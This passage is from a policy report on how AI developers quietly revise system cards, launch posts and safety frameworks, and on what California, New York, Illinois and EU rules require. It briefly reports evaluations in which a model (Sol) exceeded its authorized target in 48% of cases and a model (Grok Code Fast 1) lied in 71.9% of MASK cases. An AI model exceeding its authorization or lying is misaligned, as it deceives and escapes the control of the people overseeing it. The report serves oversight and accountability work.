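The text of the later copies doesn't include the 30% estimate. OpenAI may have removed it, or it may have been in a chart, which a text copy would miss. The 2:23 and 5:20 snapshots could help show which. If OpenAI did delete the estimate, that edit mattered more than most of those in Fortune's report, because readers needed the estimate to interpret one of the post's headline results.

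### The post and the system card since then

The later copies of the launch post have no correction note, changelog or "last updated" date. The changes to the scores meet both tests for a quiet revision. The ExploitBench footnote comes closest to a notice because it gives both of Sol's scores, but it doesn't mention that OpenAI had published 11.5% in the table, or when OpenAI changed the figure back to 5.5%.

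OpenAI made other edits that Fortune didn't report. In the introduction to an early copy of *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promises access through its API and Amazon's cloud service. Later copies add Microsoft's cloud service and a quotation from Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who calls Astra the best model the foundation has tested. The Microsoft edit is routine, but the quotation puts an outside endorsement near the top of the post, and readers can't tell that OpenAI added it after publication.

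The web version of the system card has a change log just below the title, where OpenAI recorded six changes between September 9 and September 29. In one entry, OpenAI explains that it removed a chart to reduce confusion and describes what it rewrote in the surrounding text. OpenAI began using this log within a week of the launch but didn't keep one for the launch post, which is more widely read.

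In the launch post's introduction, OpenAI writes that Sol went beyond its authorized target in 48% of cases in a test with difficult or impossible tasks, and that Astra never did. On September 9, OpenAI revised the card to clarify how this test relates to Astra's training and to add that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The post's introduction does not include that warning.

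On September 22, OpenAI logged a correction to Astra's HealthBench scores in the card because it had misconfigured the earlier tests. The entry doesn't include the old or new scores or specify which versions of HealthBench the mistake affected. The launch post lists 63.4% for Astra on HealthBench Professional, without indicating whether that score came from the misconfigured tests.

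## Other documented cases, from single sentences to safety commitments

Most of the other documented cases involve changes to wording rather than scores. They range from a sentence that OpenAI deleted from a system card within hours to a promise that Anthropic openly dropped from its safety policy.

### The missing sentence in the GPT-4.5 card

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025. In the first version of the system card, OpenAI (2025) began the section on dangerous capabilities with "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model, but it is OpenAI's largest LLM", where a frontier model is one at the leading edge of what AI can do. In the same sentence, OpenAI wrote that the model had more than ten times GPT-4's computational efficiency. The next version of the card doesn't include the sentence.

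Reporters noticed the same day. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, wrote that the company deleted the line hours later, "for reasons unclear". TechCrunch added a note about the deletion to its launch report at 2:40 p.m. Pacific time. The note survives in a repost, Kowatek's *OpenAI unveils GPT-4.5 ‘Orion,’ its largest AI model yet*. The Wayback Machine had captured TechCrunch's report at 12:12 p.m. These times date the deletion less precisely than two snapshots of the card would, because TechCrunch's reporter may have opened the first file well before noon.

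The first file may never have been the official card. VentureBeat describes it as a leaked version that revealed benchmark results ahead of the announcement. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, a newsletter post, says that the card became public before OpenAI's livestream and launch post, and that the card linked from the launch post lacks the sentence. If OpenAI linked to the corrected card from the start, the deleted sentence was in a draft that got out early. But Fortune and TechCrunch date the deletion to after the release, and the first file was on OpenAI's own server. A snapshot of the launch post from its first few minutes could settle this by showing which file it linked to.

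OpenAI seems to have uploaded the revised card as a new file and changed the link, rather than overwriting the first file. VentureBeat attached the early version to its article under the name gpt-4-5-system-card, and a copy uploaded to Hugging Face as *GPT-4.5-System-Card* has the same file name. By March 3, the card was at an address ending in gpt-4-5-system-card-2272025.pdf, which includes the release date. A reader can test this by looking up both addresses in the Wayback Machine's index. If every capture of the shorter address has the same digest, OpenAI probably never replaced that file.

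A spokesperson told VentureBeat that the sentence was inaccurate, but VentureBeat doesn't report which part was wrong. The sentence claimed that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model, that it was OpenAI's largest, and that it was more than ten times as efficient as GPT-4. OpenAI can't have meant the claim about size, because it still calls GPT-4.5 its "largest and most knowledgeable model yet" on the web page for the *GPT-4.5 system card*. The correction must therefore concern the efficiency figure, which would be routine, or the frontier claim, which would matter more.

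Mowshowitz explains why in *On GPT-4.5*. Some of OpenAI's safety commitments apply only to frontier models, so if OpenAI decides which models are at the frontier, it also decides when those commitments apply. He asked OpenAI to confirm that GPT-4.5 was a frontier model, and that any future model trained with more computing power than its predecessors would automatically count as one. It didn't help OpenAI's case that its launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025), placed the model "at the frontier of what is possible in unsupervised learning", the training method that the company had scaled up.

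The two statements can both be true, because a model can be the largest of its kind without being the most capable overall. In the first version of the card, OpenAI also said that GPT-4.5 performed worse than its reasoning models on most tests of dangerous capabilities. The label made little practical difference to GPT-4.5. OpenAI ran those tests anyway, and its safety advisory group rated the model a medium risk, the highest rating at which the company's rules allowed it to release a model.

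If the first file counts as published, this was a quiet revision. A June 2026 copy of OpenAI's page for the card has no notice of the change, and none of the reports mentions a notice in the new PDF. VentureBeat also describes "notable differences" between the versions, and this sentence was only one of them, so the two PDFs are worth comparing in full.

### Google's early card for Gemini 3 Pro

On November 18, 2025, Google published its model card for Gemini 3 Pro before announcing the model, then took the card down. A reader posted a copy of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) at 13:16 Central European Time and warned that the release version would supersede it within hours. On Hacker News, another reader noticed that day's date and the label "v2" in the file's internal title. Google had evidently meant to publish the file that day but put it online too soon.

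The mirror includes the sentence that introduces the benchmark results, but not the table itself. A Hacker News user called scrlk typed out the table in the discussion *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card [pdf]* (2025), including scores of 37.5% on Humanity's Last Exam and 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles.

Google later put the released card at the same address as the withdrawn one. The released card's opening paragraphs match the mirror word for word, and Gallagher later gave the same ARC-AGI-2 score for the model, 31.1%, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Google therefore probably released much the same text it had withdrawn, but these matches don't cover the safety results.

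A full comparison should start with the section on severe risks. In the withdrawn card, Google reported that the model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges on one cybersecurity test and none of 13 on a newer one. The model had met the "alert threshold", an early warning, but Google judged that it had not reached the critical capability level. A change to that judgment between morning and evening would be important.

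A footnote is also worth checking, because in it Google explained the order of the table by comparing it with earlier versions of the card for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a different model. Someone seems to have copied this text from an older card and forgotten to update it. If Google fixed it before release, the correction would be harmless.

The comparison also can't rely on text alone, because Google marked improvements in green and regressions in red, and the mirror has lost the colors. The text safety score changed by −10.4%, which is probably an improvement despite the minus sign, because Google says in the same passage that Gemini 3 Pro outperformed the previous model on safety. A word-by-word diff would not show whether Google had changed the color of that number.

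Google published the file early, withdrew it and then restored it. This changed when people could read the document, but there is no public evidence that Google quietly revised it. Because Google reused the address, a link from that morning now opens the release version with no sign of an earlier file, so readers need the mirror to compare the two.

### Anthropic's security requirement for ASL-3

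In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed an ASL-3 security requirement eight days before announcing that it had put ASL-3 protections in place for Claude Opus 4. The requirement concerned theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated May 14, no longer required safeguards to stop "sophisticated insiders", meaning staff who had access to systems that process the weights, or could request it. The previous version had excluded insiders only when a state was behind them.

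Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, drew attention to the change shortly after the launch. Anthropic considered it minor, but Greenblatt wasn't sure it was. Nobody outside the company knew what share of its employees could get that kind of access, and Anthropic hadn't explained which systems it meant. The exception was small if only a few engineers qualified, but if most of the technical staff did, Anthropic had dropped much of its protection against theft by employees.

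Greenblatt wrote that a temporary period of weaker security for Opus 4 was not that big a deal. He worried more that outsiders could not check whether Anthropic was complying with its policy and might not hear about it if the company fell short.

Anthropic disclosed the revision by giving the policy a new version number and linking a redline from its version history. Greenblatt used the redline and said he appreciated it. As with the ASL-4 promise that Anthropic had dropped in March, the disagreement is about whether the company made the change prominent enough.

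The timing suggests two explanations. Anthropic may have found that it could not meet the old standard in time, or it may have noticed while preparing for ASL-3 that the old wording required more than the company had intended. The first explanation would be much more likely if an internal assessment from before May 14 listed theft by staff with access to the weights as an unsolved problem.

### Team pages, tax filings and contracts

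Developers also describe their aims outside what most people consider safety documents. In March 2025, TechCrunch reported that Google had edited the web page of its Responsible AI and Human Centered Technology team. Compared with archived copies, the page had lost words such as "diversity", "equity" and "marginalized communities", which Google had removed or replaced. In places, Google had changed "diverse" to "varied" or "numerous". The Midas Project, a watchdog group, had spotted the edits. Google didn't immediately respond to TechCrunch's questions.

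Each substitution is small, and "varied" can mean the same as "diverse". Together, though, they changed whom a reader would think the team's research was meant to help, so the page meets the first test for a quiet revision. It apparently meets the second too, because readers learned of the edits from a watchdog and a reporter. But a team page isn't a commitment, and the edits don't show whether or when Google changed its research.

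As a US nonprofit, OpenAI describes its mission in a tax return every year. It used to say that it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its filing for 2024, OpenAI dropped both "safely" and the clause about money, and gave its aim as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

OpenAI files a new return each year and the old ones stay public, so this change did not revise a published document. Willison put the yearly statements into a Git repository so that readers could see each change as a diff. The new wording is close to the mission that OpenAI had given on its website for years, so OpenAI may simply have made the two consistent. But it was also turning its business into a more conventional company at the time, which would be a reason to drop the clause about financial return. Either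 explanation could be true without any change in OpenAI's safety work, and the tax return alone can't show whether that work changed.

Willison also traced the history of the "AGI clause" in OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft. OpenAI used to state on its website that Microsoft's license covered only technology from before artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had been reached. In October 2025, the two companies announced that an independent panel would have to verify any such decision. Although this change was public, readers still need archived pages to see how OpenAI described the arrangement on its site in earlier years.

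### A commitment that Anthropic weakened openly

Anthropic made a much bigger change in February 2026, when it released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions consisted largely of "if-then" commitments to put specific safeguards in place or pause if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability. According to Gallagher, version 3.0 dropped the core commitment to pause development if the company couldn't meet its safety thresholds.

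Anthropic published this change in a new numbered version, so nobody had to compare snapshots to find it. People at the company also explained the decision in public. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a less obvious reason. Under the old policy, finding that a model was dangerous could force a commercially devastating slowdown. He said this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgments as a result, but he argues that a strict rule can make the measurements it depends on less reliable, because the people applying it have so much to lose from one of the possible results.

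Critics accept that the pressure exists but see it as a reason to take the decision away from the developer rather than relax the rule. AI Safety Newsletter's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* describes the new policy as favoring voluntary restraint over hard commitments, and describes a race to the bottom in which each company points to the others. Gallagher recalls that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate them.

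Karnofsky's argument is less convincing because dropping the commitment to pause reduced the pressure without removing it. Anthropic still publishes capability thresholds and judges its own models against them, so a finding of danger still has bad consequences for the company. Those consequences are less serious than before because such a finding no longer commits the company to pausing.

Version 3.0 weakened a central promise, a larger change than OpenAI's deletion of one sentence from the GPT-4.5 card, but readers know far more about the reasons for it. They can compare the old and new commitments and read two explanations from named people. For the GPT-4.5 deletion, they have only a spokesperson's remark that the sentence was inaccurate.

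### What the Watchtower counts

The Midas Project, which spotted Google's edits, tracks such changes systematically. Its home page, *Holding The Hyperscalers Accountable*, describes the group as a nonprofit that monitors, investigates and reports on leading AI companies. Its public dashboard, Watchtower, lists changes to those companies' safety policies and violations of them, according to Gallagher, who writes about its findings.

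Changes and violations are different things, and a company can break a policy without editing a word of it. Gallagher describes four cases from the dashboard:

| Company and model | Published rule | What the company did | Did it change the rule's text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | A "High" rating for cybersecurity capability should trigger safeguards against misalignment. | It gave the model this rating but argued that the rule didn't require those safeguards. | No |
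| Google, Gemini 3 Deep Think (February 2026) | Google evaluates updates that bring a material increase in performance. | It relied at first on its evaluations of an earlier model. | No |
| xAI, Grok Code Fast 1 (August 2025) | xAI won't deploy a model that lies more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. | It released a model that scored 71.9%. | No |
| Anthropic, RSP version 3.0 (February 2026) | Anthropic pauses if it can't meet its safety thresholds. | It dropped the commitment. | Yes, openly |

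None of the four was a quiet revision. The first three are still relevant because each company narrowed its rule's meaning after publication without changing the text, which a diff can't detect.

Gallagher points out that OpenAI writes in the introduction to its safety report that it is "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledges on page 29 that its measures may not appear to meet the required standard. OpenAI responded that its policy was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that can also work autonomously for long periods, an ability it says it has no robust way to measure. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, another commentator, both concluded that the policy wasn't ambiguous. The simplest remedy would have been to edit the policy and log the edit before releasing the model, so that readers knew about the exception in advance.

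xAI made a similar exception. It published the 50% limit in August 2025 and released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later, explaining that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it acts on its own, as coding models often do. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just under the limit. That could reflect real progress, but a result so close to the line is a good reason to check the test settings, since a slightly different run might have ended up on the other side.

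On February 12, 2026, Google released an updated Deep Think mode without its own model card. The mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run more safety evaluations before the launch. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card, which Google's list of model cards dates to February 19. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along.

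Gallagher's claim is plausible but not proven. Deep Think gives a model more time to reason, which alone can raise scores on puzzles like these, though an increase of more than 50 points would be very large. If Gallagher is right, people spent seven days using a model whose card Google hadn't published, and comparing the Gemini 3 Pro card with its earlier versions would not have revealed this.

The Watchtower is therefore a good place to find cases, but its total would not be a count of quiet revisions, because it also includes open changes, broken rules and disputed interpretations. Each entry has to be checked separately for whether the company changed a text and whether it told readers.

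### How common quiet revision is

Nobody knows how common quiet revisions are. They come to light when someone has kept the earlier text, and people mostly keep documents that are already famous. Thousands of people were waiting for GPT-4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but far fewer would notice if a developer deleted a sentence from a small speech model's card six months after release.

The known cases are also concentrated in a few companies, and all those described here involve OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI. Fewer people may be comparing versions of documents from Meta and the Chinese developers, especially documents in Chinese, so this doesn't show that those companies edit theirs less often.

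Counting cases by company would also be unfair to developers that disclose their revisions. Anthropic appears often in discussions of revised cards partly because it publishes changelogs, which make its corrections easy to find and criticize. Revisions are much harder to find when a developer replaces its files without comment, so a ranking based on known revisions could easily put the most open company last.

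Counting alerts from automated trackers wouldn't work either, because the trackers flag trivial changes, and not only on OpenAI's pages. In August 2026, ConductAtlas recorded that Google had reordered the list of recent model cards on the page for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google's list still dates that card to February 19, which is reasonable if only the links around it changed. Counting such alerts as revisions would make the rate far too high.

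A proper count would start with a list of documents that the researchers fix in advance, before they know which ones will change. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from a nonprofit that tests AI models, is a possible starting point. A copy from March 2025 lists policies from at least eleven companies, including less closely watched ones such as NAVER, G42 and Cohere. But a dozen policies are too few. If a study followed 12 documents for a year and found no quiet revisions, the true yearly share could still be as high as 22%, because:

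(1 − 0.22)¹² ≈ 5%

Even if developers quietly revised 22% of all such documents every year, a sample of 12 would include no revised documents about one time in twenty. If a sample of 300 included none, the same reasoning would give an upper limit of about 1%. To reach that number, the study would need system cards and launch posts as well as policies. It would also need many developers, because a company tends to handle all its documents in the same way, so 300 documents from three companies would provide much less evidence than 300 from fifty.

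The study would also have to save copies often enough. Suppose the original text is online for d hours after release, and the researchers save a copy every T hours, starting at a random point in the cycle. If d is no larger than T, the probability that they catch the original is:

P = d / T

For a sentence that a developer deletes after three hours, as may have happened with GPT-4.5, this gives:

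| Time between copies | Chance of catching the original |
|---|---|
| 3 hours or less | 100% |
| 6 hours | 50% |
| 1 day | 12.5% |
| 1 week | 1.8% |

A daily tracker would miss seven of eight such edits. Saving a copy every hour for the first two days and once a day afterwards would catch most of them with modest resources. The researchers would need to save the PDFs as well as the pages.

Researchers could use the changes that developers log to estimate how many revisions they still miss. If developers log 40 revisions during the year and the researchers detect 36 of them without looking at the changelogs, their detection rate is about 90%, and they could adjust the count of unlogged revisions accordingly. The adjustment would probably be too small, because developers are less likely to log edits made within minutes of publication, and those are the hardest to catch.

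Next, people would have to judge which changes affect the meaning. The fairest method is to show two readers each pair of passages in random order, with the developer's name removed, and ask whether the two versions would lead someone to believe different things. The researchers should publish how often the readers disagreed. They should look for a notice of the change only after this step, so that a good changelog doesn't influence the readers' judgment.

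The results would give two rates that people often confuse. The first is the share of documents quietly revised in a year, which readers could use to judge how far to trust a link. The second is the share of meaningful revisions that developers make without a notice, which measures how open developers are. A company that constantly revises its cards and logs nine out of ten changes could do badly on the first measure and well on the second.

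Researchers have already used a similar design on the models themselves. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that repeatedly tests which topics models refuse to discuss. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, and DeepSeek in English and Chinese, on a fixed set of more than 400 social issues, and found evidence of policy changes that the companies had not announced. Because they chose the issues in advance, they didn't have to wait for a user to notice a change and complain.

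An easier first step would be to take a random sample of model cards on Hugging Face, where Git usually preserves every version. Researchers could study past years without having saved copies at the time. The sample would show how often developers change the meaning of a card after publication, and how often they mention the change in the card itself. These rates would apply only to open-weight models, and strictly speaking none of the edits would be hidden, because readers can easily open the version history.

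## What the law requires when a safety document is changed

Most of the disclosure described so far was voluntary. But since January 1, 2026, a California law has covered the safety documents of the largest AI developers, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union has its own rules for developers that offer models there.

A law can require a developer to publish a document, announce that it has changed, or keep the old version, and each duty can apply without the others. All four sets of rules require some publication or reporting, but they require much less when a document changes. Only the EU's rules clearly require developers to keep earlier versions, and the public has no right to see them.

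### California's rule on changed frameworks

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The strictest duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. They must publish and comply with a frontier AI framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

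A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the modified framework and a justification for the change. SB 53 doesn't define the term, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out. Heron's change from "will test" to "aim to involve" would probably count, but the developer is the first to judge whether it does.

The rule requires much less than a good correction notice would contain. The developer doesn't have to quote the old wording, mark the changes or link to the previous version. A developer that removed a promise might satisfy the rule by writing that it had updated its testing process to match best practice, and readers might never learn that the promise was gone.

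The deadline may also let a developer release a model under weaker rules before publishing them. If a developer weakens its framework on June 1 and releases a model under the new rules on June 10, it seems to have until July 1 to publish the new framework, so the public could learn of the weaker rules three weeks after the release.

### System cards under SB 53

A developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They can put all this in a system card, so the law now requires some of the text in many cards.

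SB 53 requires a new report when a developer changes a model enough, but not when it only edits the model card. Each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether a change is big enough to require a report. The law sets a deadline for putting the report online, but has no rule on how long it must stay there or what the developer must do if it edits the text.

Correcting a score in a system card therefore doesn't trigger either rule. On June 25, 2026, Anthropic changed the alignment risk in the summary of the Claude Fable 5 card from "low" to "very low". It logged the change, although the change probably didn't trigger either rule. SB 53 was in force, and the change was to a risk finding, but the card isn't Anthropic's framework and the correction didn't come with a new model.

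A third rule, which could apply to some corrections, bars developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage it. It also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The rule covers statements made anywhere, including in launch posts, but exempts those that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

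Most benchmark scores have little to do with catastrophic risk. The ExploitBench result, which covers exploiting security flaws, is the most relevant of the scores that OpenAI changed in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra. A wrong score on a biological weapons test would be more likely to break the law, though an honest and reasonable mistake would still be exempt.

The law is less clear about a developer that learns such a score is wrong and leaves it online. The exemption depends on how the developer made the statement, and SB 53 doesn't address whether leaving it up counts as making it again. A cautious developer would correct the score, but this rule doesn't require it to tell readers about the correction.

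The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. It applies only to large developers, although smaller ones must also publish a basic transparency report and avoid false statements. Gallagher argues that a $1 million penalty does little to deter a company like Anthropic, whose revenue is reportedly approaching $20 billion a year.

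### New York and Illinois

New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025 and then amended it to follow California's law closely. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), legislators copied California's framework requirements and added a matching requirement for a transparency report. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that developers must update their frameworks every year, or sooner after a material modification. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, written while the amendment was pending, describes the same 30-day limit and duty to publish a justification.

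The amendment weakened the law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, it cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. It also dropped the annual independent audit.

The original act required developers to keep an unredacted copy of their safety protocol, "including revisions", for as long as the model was deployed plus five years, according to *Guide to the RAISE Act*. It did not require them to publish the old versions. The amendment replaced the protocol with a framework like California's, so anyone relying on the retention rule should check that it is still in the amended text.

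Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 7, 2026. The law has the same 30-day rule for changed frameworks, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Its maximum penalties match New York's. From 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). The auditor must evaluate whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and identify any material deviations, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains.

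The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the text the governor signed, gives the auditor access to unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, and keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus five years. In this version, the developer does not need a framework until 2028, so the 30-day rule may have little effect before then.

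The same version requires developers to provide summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format. This would help anyone comparing two versions of a card, because they wouldn't have to extract the text from a PDF and clean it up first.

An auditor could check whether a change the developer treated as minor was actually material. But the auditor can compare only the versions that still exist, and the developer's duty to keep the audit report doesn't cover superseded frameworks.

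### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to draw up technical documentation and keep it up to date, as the law firm Freshfields explains. Companies can use the *Code of Practice* (2025) from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, to show that they comply. The Code binds only companies that sign it. According to the European Commission, the transparency chapter is for all providers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter is for the few whose models are advanced enough to pose what the act calls systemic risk.

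The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) has the clearest rule on old versions. Signatories must update their model documentation when the relevant facts change, and keep previous versions until ten years after they placed the model on the market. A developer that replaced a document nine years after release would therefore have to keep the old one for only one more year.

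Access to this documentation is limited:

- The AI Office can request it, for itself or for national authorities, when it needs the information to do its job.
- Companies that build products on the model can request the parts intended for them, usually within 14 days, but only in the latest version.
- The public has no right to see it, though the Code encourages signatories to consider publishing some of it.

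A company that built a product on the model because of an earlier version of its safety document therefore has no right under the Code to see that version again.

The safety chapter covers two more documents, a framework similar to California's and a Model Report in which the developer justifies its conclusion that a model's risks are acceptable. Whenever a signatory updates either one, it must include a changelog explaining how and why it made the change, with a version number and a date. It must give the AI Office access to the new version within five business days of approving it. For a Model Report, the AI Office can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if the developer is acting in good faith and provides an interim report.

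This is close to what Anthropic does voluntarily in its system cards, but the readers are regulators. Signatories only have to publish a summary of these documents and their updates, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would make their safeguards less effective. The Code doesn't require them to publish the changelog with the summary.

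### Anthropic's two frameworks

On December 19, 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF). Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said that the FCF would be its framework for SB 53 and other regulations, and that its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) would remain voluntary.

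When Anthropic changes the FCF materially, it must publish a justification within 30 days. It apparently has no such duty when it changes the RSP, which has had far more public attention, because the law requires a developer to publish "a" framework and Anthropic has named the FCF as its own. One could argue that the RSP is also a frontier AI framework, since SB 53 defines the term broadly enough to cover any documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk.

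Anthropic says it keeps the documents separate because it wants the RSP to describe what it considers best practice, even where that differs from the law, and because it doesn't want to expand the policy to cover every legal obligation. The two documents also use "catastrophic risk" differently. In version 3.4 of the RSP, Anthropic explains that the term refers there to the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, and not to thresholds like those in SB 53. An accident that killed 60 people could therefore be catastrophic under the law but not under the policy.

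The Midas Project objects to this "dual-track system". Gallagher describes the FCF as significantly thinner than the RSP, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. The law therefore enforces the vague FCF but not the detailed promises in the RSP. Gallagher adds that an audit wouldn't solve this, because Anthropic would probably pass one against a framework designed to be easy to follow.

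Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty, so every specific promise it adds creates legal risk. If a company had to put all its commitments in one enforceable document, it might make fewer of them. Gallagher argues that companies shouldn't write the standards at all, and compares AI with accounting, where an independent board writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees it. Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites on the other side, has argued that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards.

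When Anthropic published the FCF, it argued that laws like SB 53 ensure that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". This is true of commitments in the FCF, as long as the justification is clear, but not of those in the RSP, which isn't Anthropic's legal framework. Two months later, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause from the RSP. If the RSP had been the legal framework, that change would almost certainly have been a material modification. SB 53 still wouldn't have prevented it, because the rule only requires an explanation. Anthropic explained its reasons publicly anyway, so the law would have made little difference in this case.

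The ban on false statements covers Anthropic's RSP. If the company described a safeguard there that it knew it wasn't using, it could be misleading the public about how it manages catastrophic risk.

The FCF is also harder to track. Anthropic hosts it on a separate site, its Trust Portal, where one early reader found it difficult to download or copy. Anyone tracking changes may have to save screenshots, which are much harder than text to compare by computer.

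### One lowered risk finding under each law

Suppose the developer of Heron releases a successor, Heron 2, in March 2028, when all these laws are in force. In the system card, it rates the risk that the model could help someone make a biological weapon as "moderate". Three weeks later, it changes the rating to "low" without adding a note. The developer is large enough for all the rules to apply, it offers Heron 2 in Europe, and it has signed the Code. Neither the model nor the developer's framework has changed.

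| Rules | Does the change create a duty to publish? | Must the developer announce it? | Must it keep the old text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No | No | No |
| New York | No, if the rules work as California's do | No, on the same condition | Only if the original retention rule survived |
| Illinois | No | No, though an auditor could raise it | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Only a summary, and only if necessary | To the AI Office, if the developer also updates its Model Report | It must keep its evaluation records for ten years |

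In the EU, a signatory has to update its Model Report when it has reason to think that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. A finding of lower risk strengthens that case, so it may not require an update. Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models every six months, but not if the model's capabilities and behavior haven't changed. The developer could therefore list the risk as "low" in its public card and "moderate" in its report to regulators for some time.

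The ten-year rule is also less definite for test results. The transparency chapter explicitly covers previous versions, but test results fall under a separate measure in the safety chapter. That measure requires signatories to keep the documentation up to date and retain it for ten years, and it doesn't mention superseded versions. A regulator would probably expect to find the old result, but the developer might argue that it had to keep only the current one.

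The reason for the change can alter the result:

- If the developer lowered the finding because it had added a strong new safeguard to Heron 2, it may have deployed a substantially modified version. It would then need a new transparency report in all three states. Under the Code, it would have to finish updating its Model Report before offering the changed model, if the change was significant enough to require an update.
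- If it lowered the finding because it had raised the threshold for "moderate" in its framework, the change to the framework would probably be material. It would have to publish a justification within 30 days, though it wouldn't have to add a note to the card.
- If it knew that the evidence didn't support "low", it could be breaking the ban on false statements, with a penalty of up to $1 million in California.

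In the last case, the old card would be important evidence because it would show that the developer had recently reached a different conclusion. But no rule clearly requires the developer to keep that card, so the Attorney General might have to rely on a snapshot, and on a witness or certificate to authenticate it. An employee could also help, since SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a suspected violation to the Attorney General.

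### Public access to old versions, and enforcement

None of these rules requires a developer to keep superseded text public. SB 53 requires developers to keep unredacted information for five years, but this covers only what they blacked out in a published document, not text they published in full and later deleted. Anthropic's proposal for a federal law would have developers publish system cards at deployment and update them if they substantially modify the model, but it wouldn't require them to log other edits or keep earlier versions online.

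California takes more care with its own documents. The state's Legislative Counsel digitally signed the official PDF of SB 53 to attest that nobody has altered the file since its release.

Little public information exists about enforcement. Gallagher describes two disputed releases from February 2026, after SB 53 took effect, in which OpenAI and Google may have departed from their own safety rules, but doesn't mention a penalty for either company. New York and Illinois can't enforce their laws until 2027. In Europe, much of the process is confidential, so the AI Office could challenge a revised Model Report without the public hearing about it.

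From January 2027, California must publish annual reports on safety incidents and on complaints from covered employees. These could include a complaint that a company had secretly weakened its framework, but the state will anonymize and combine the information, so readers may not be able to tell which company or document the complaint was about.
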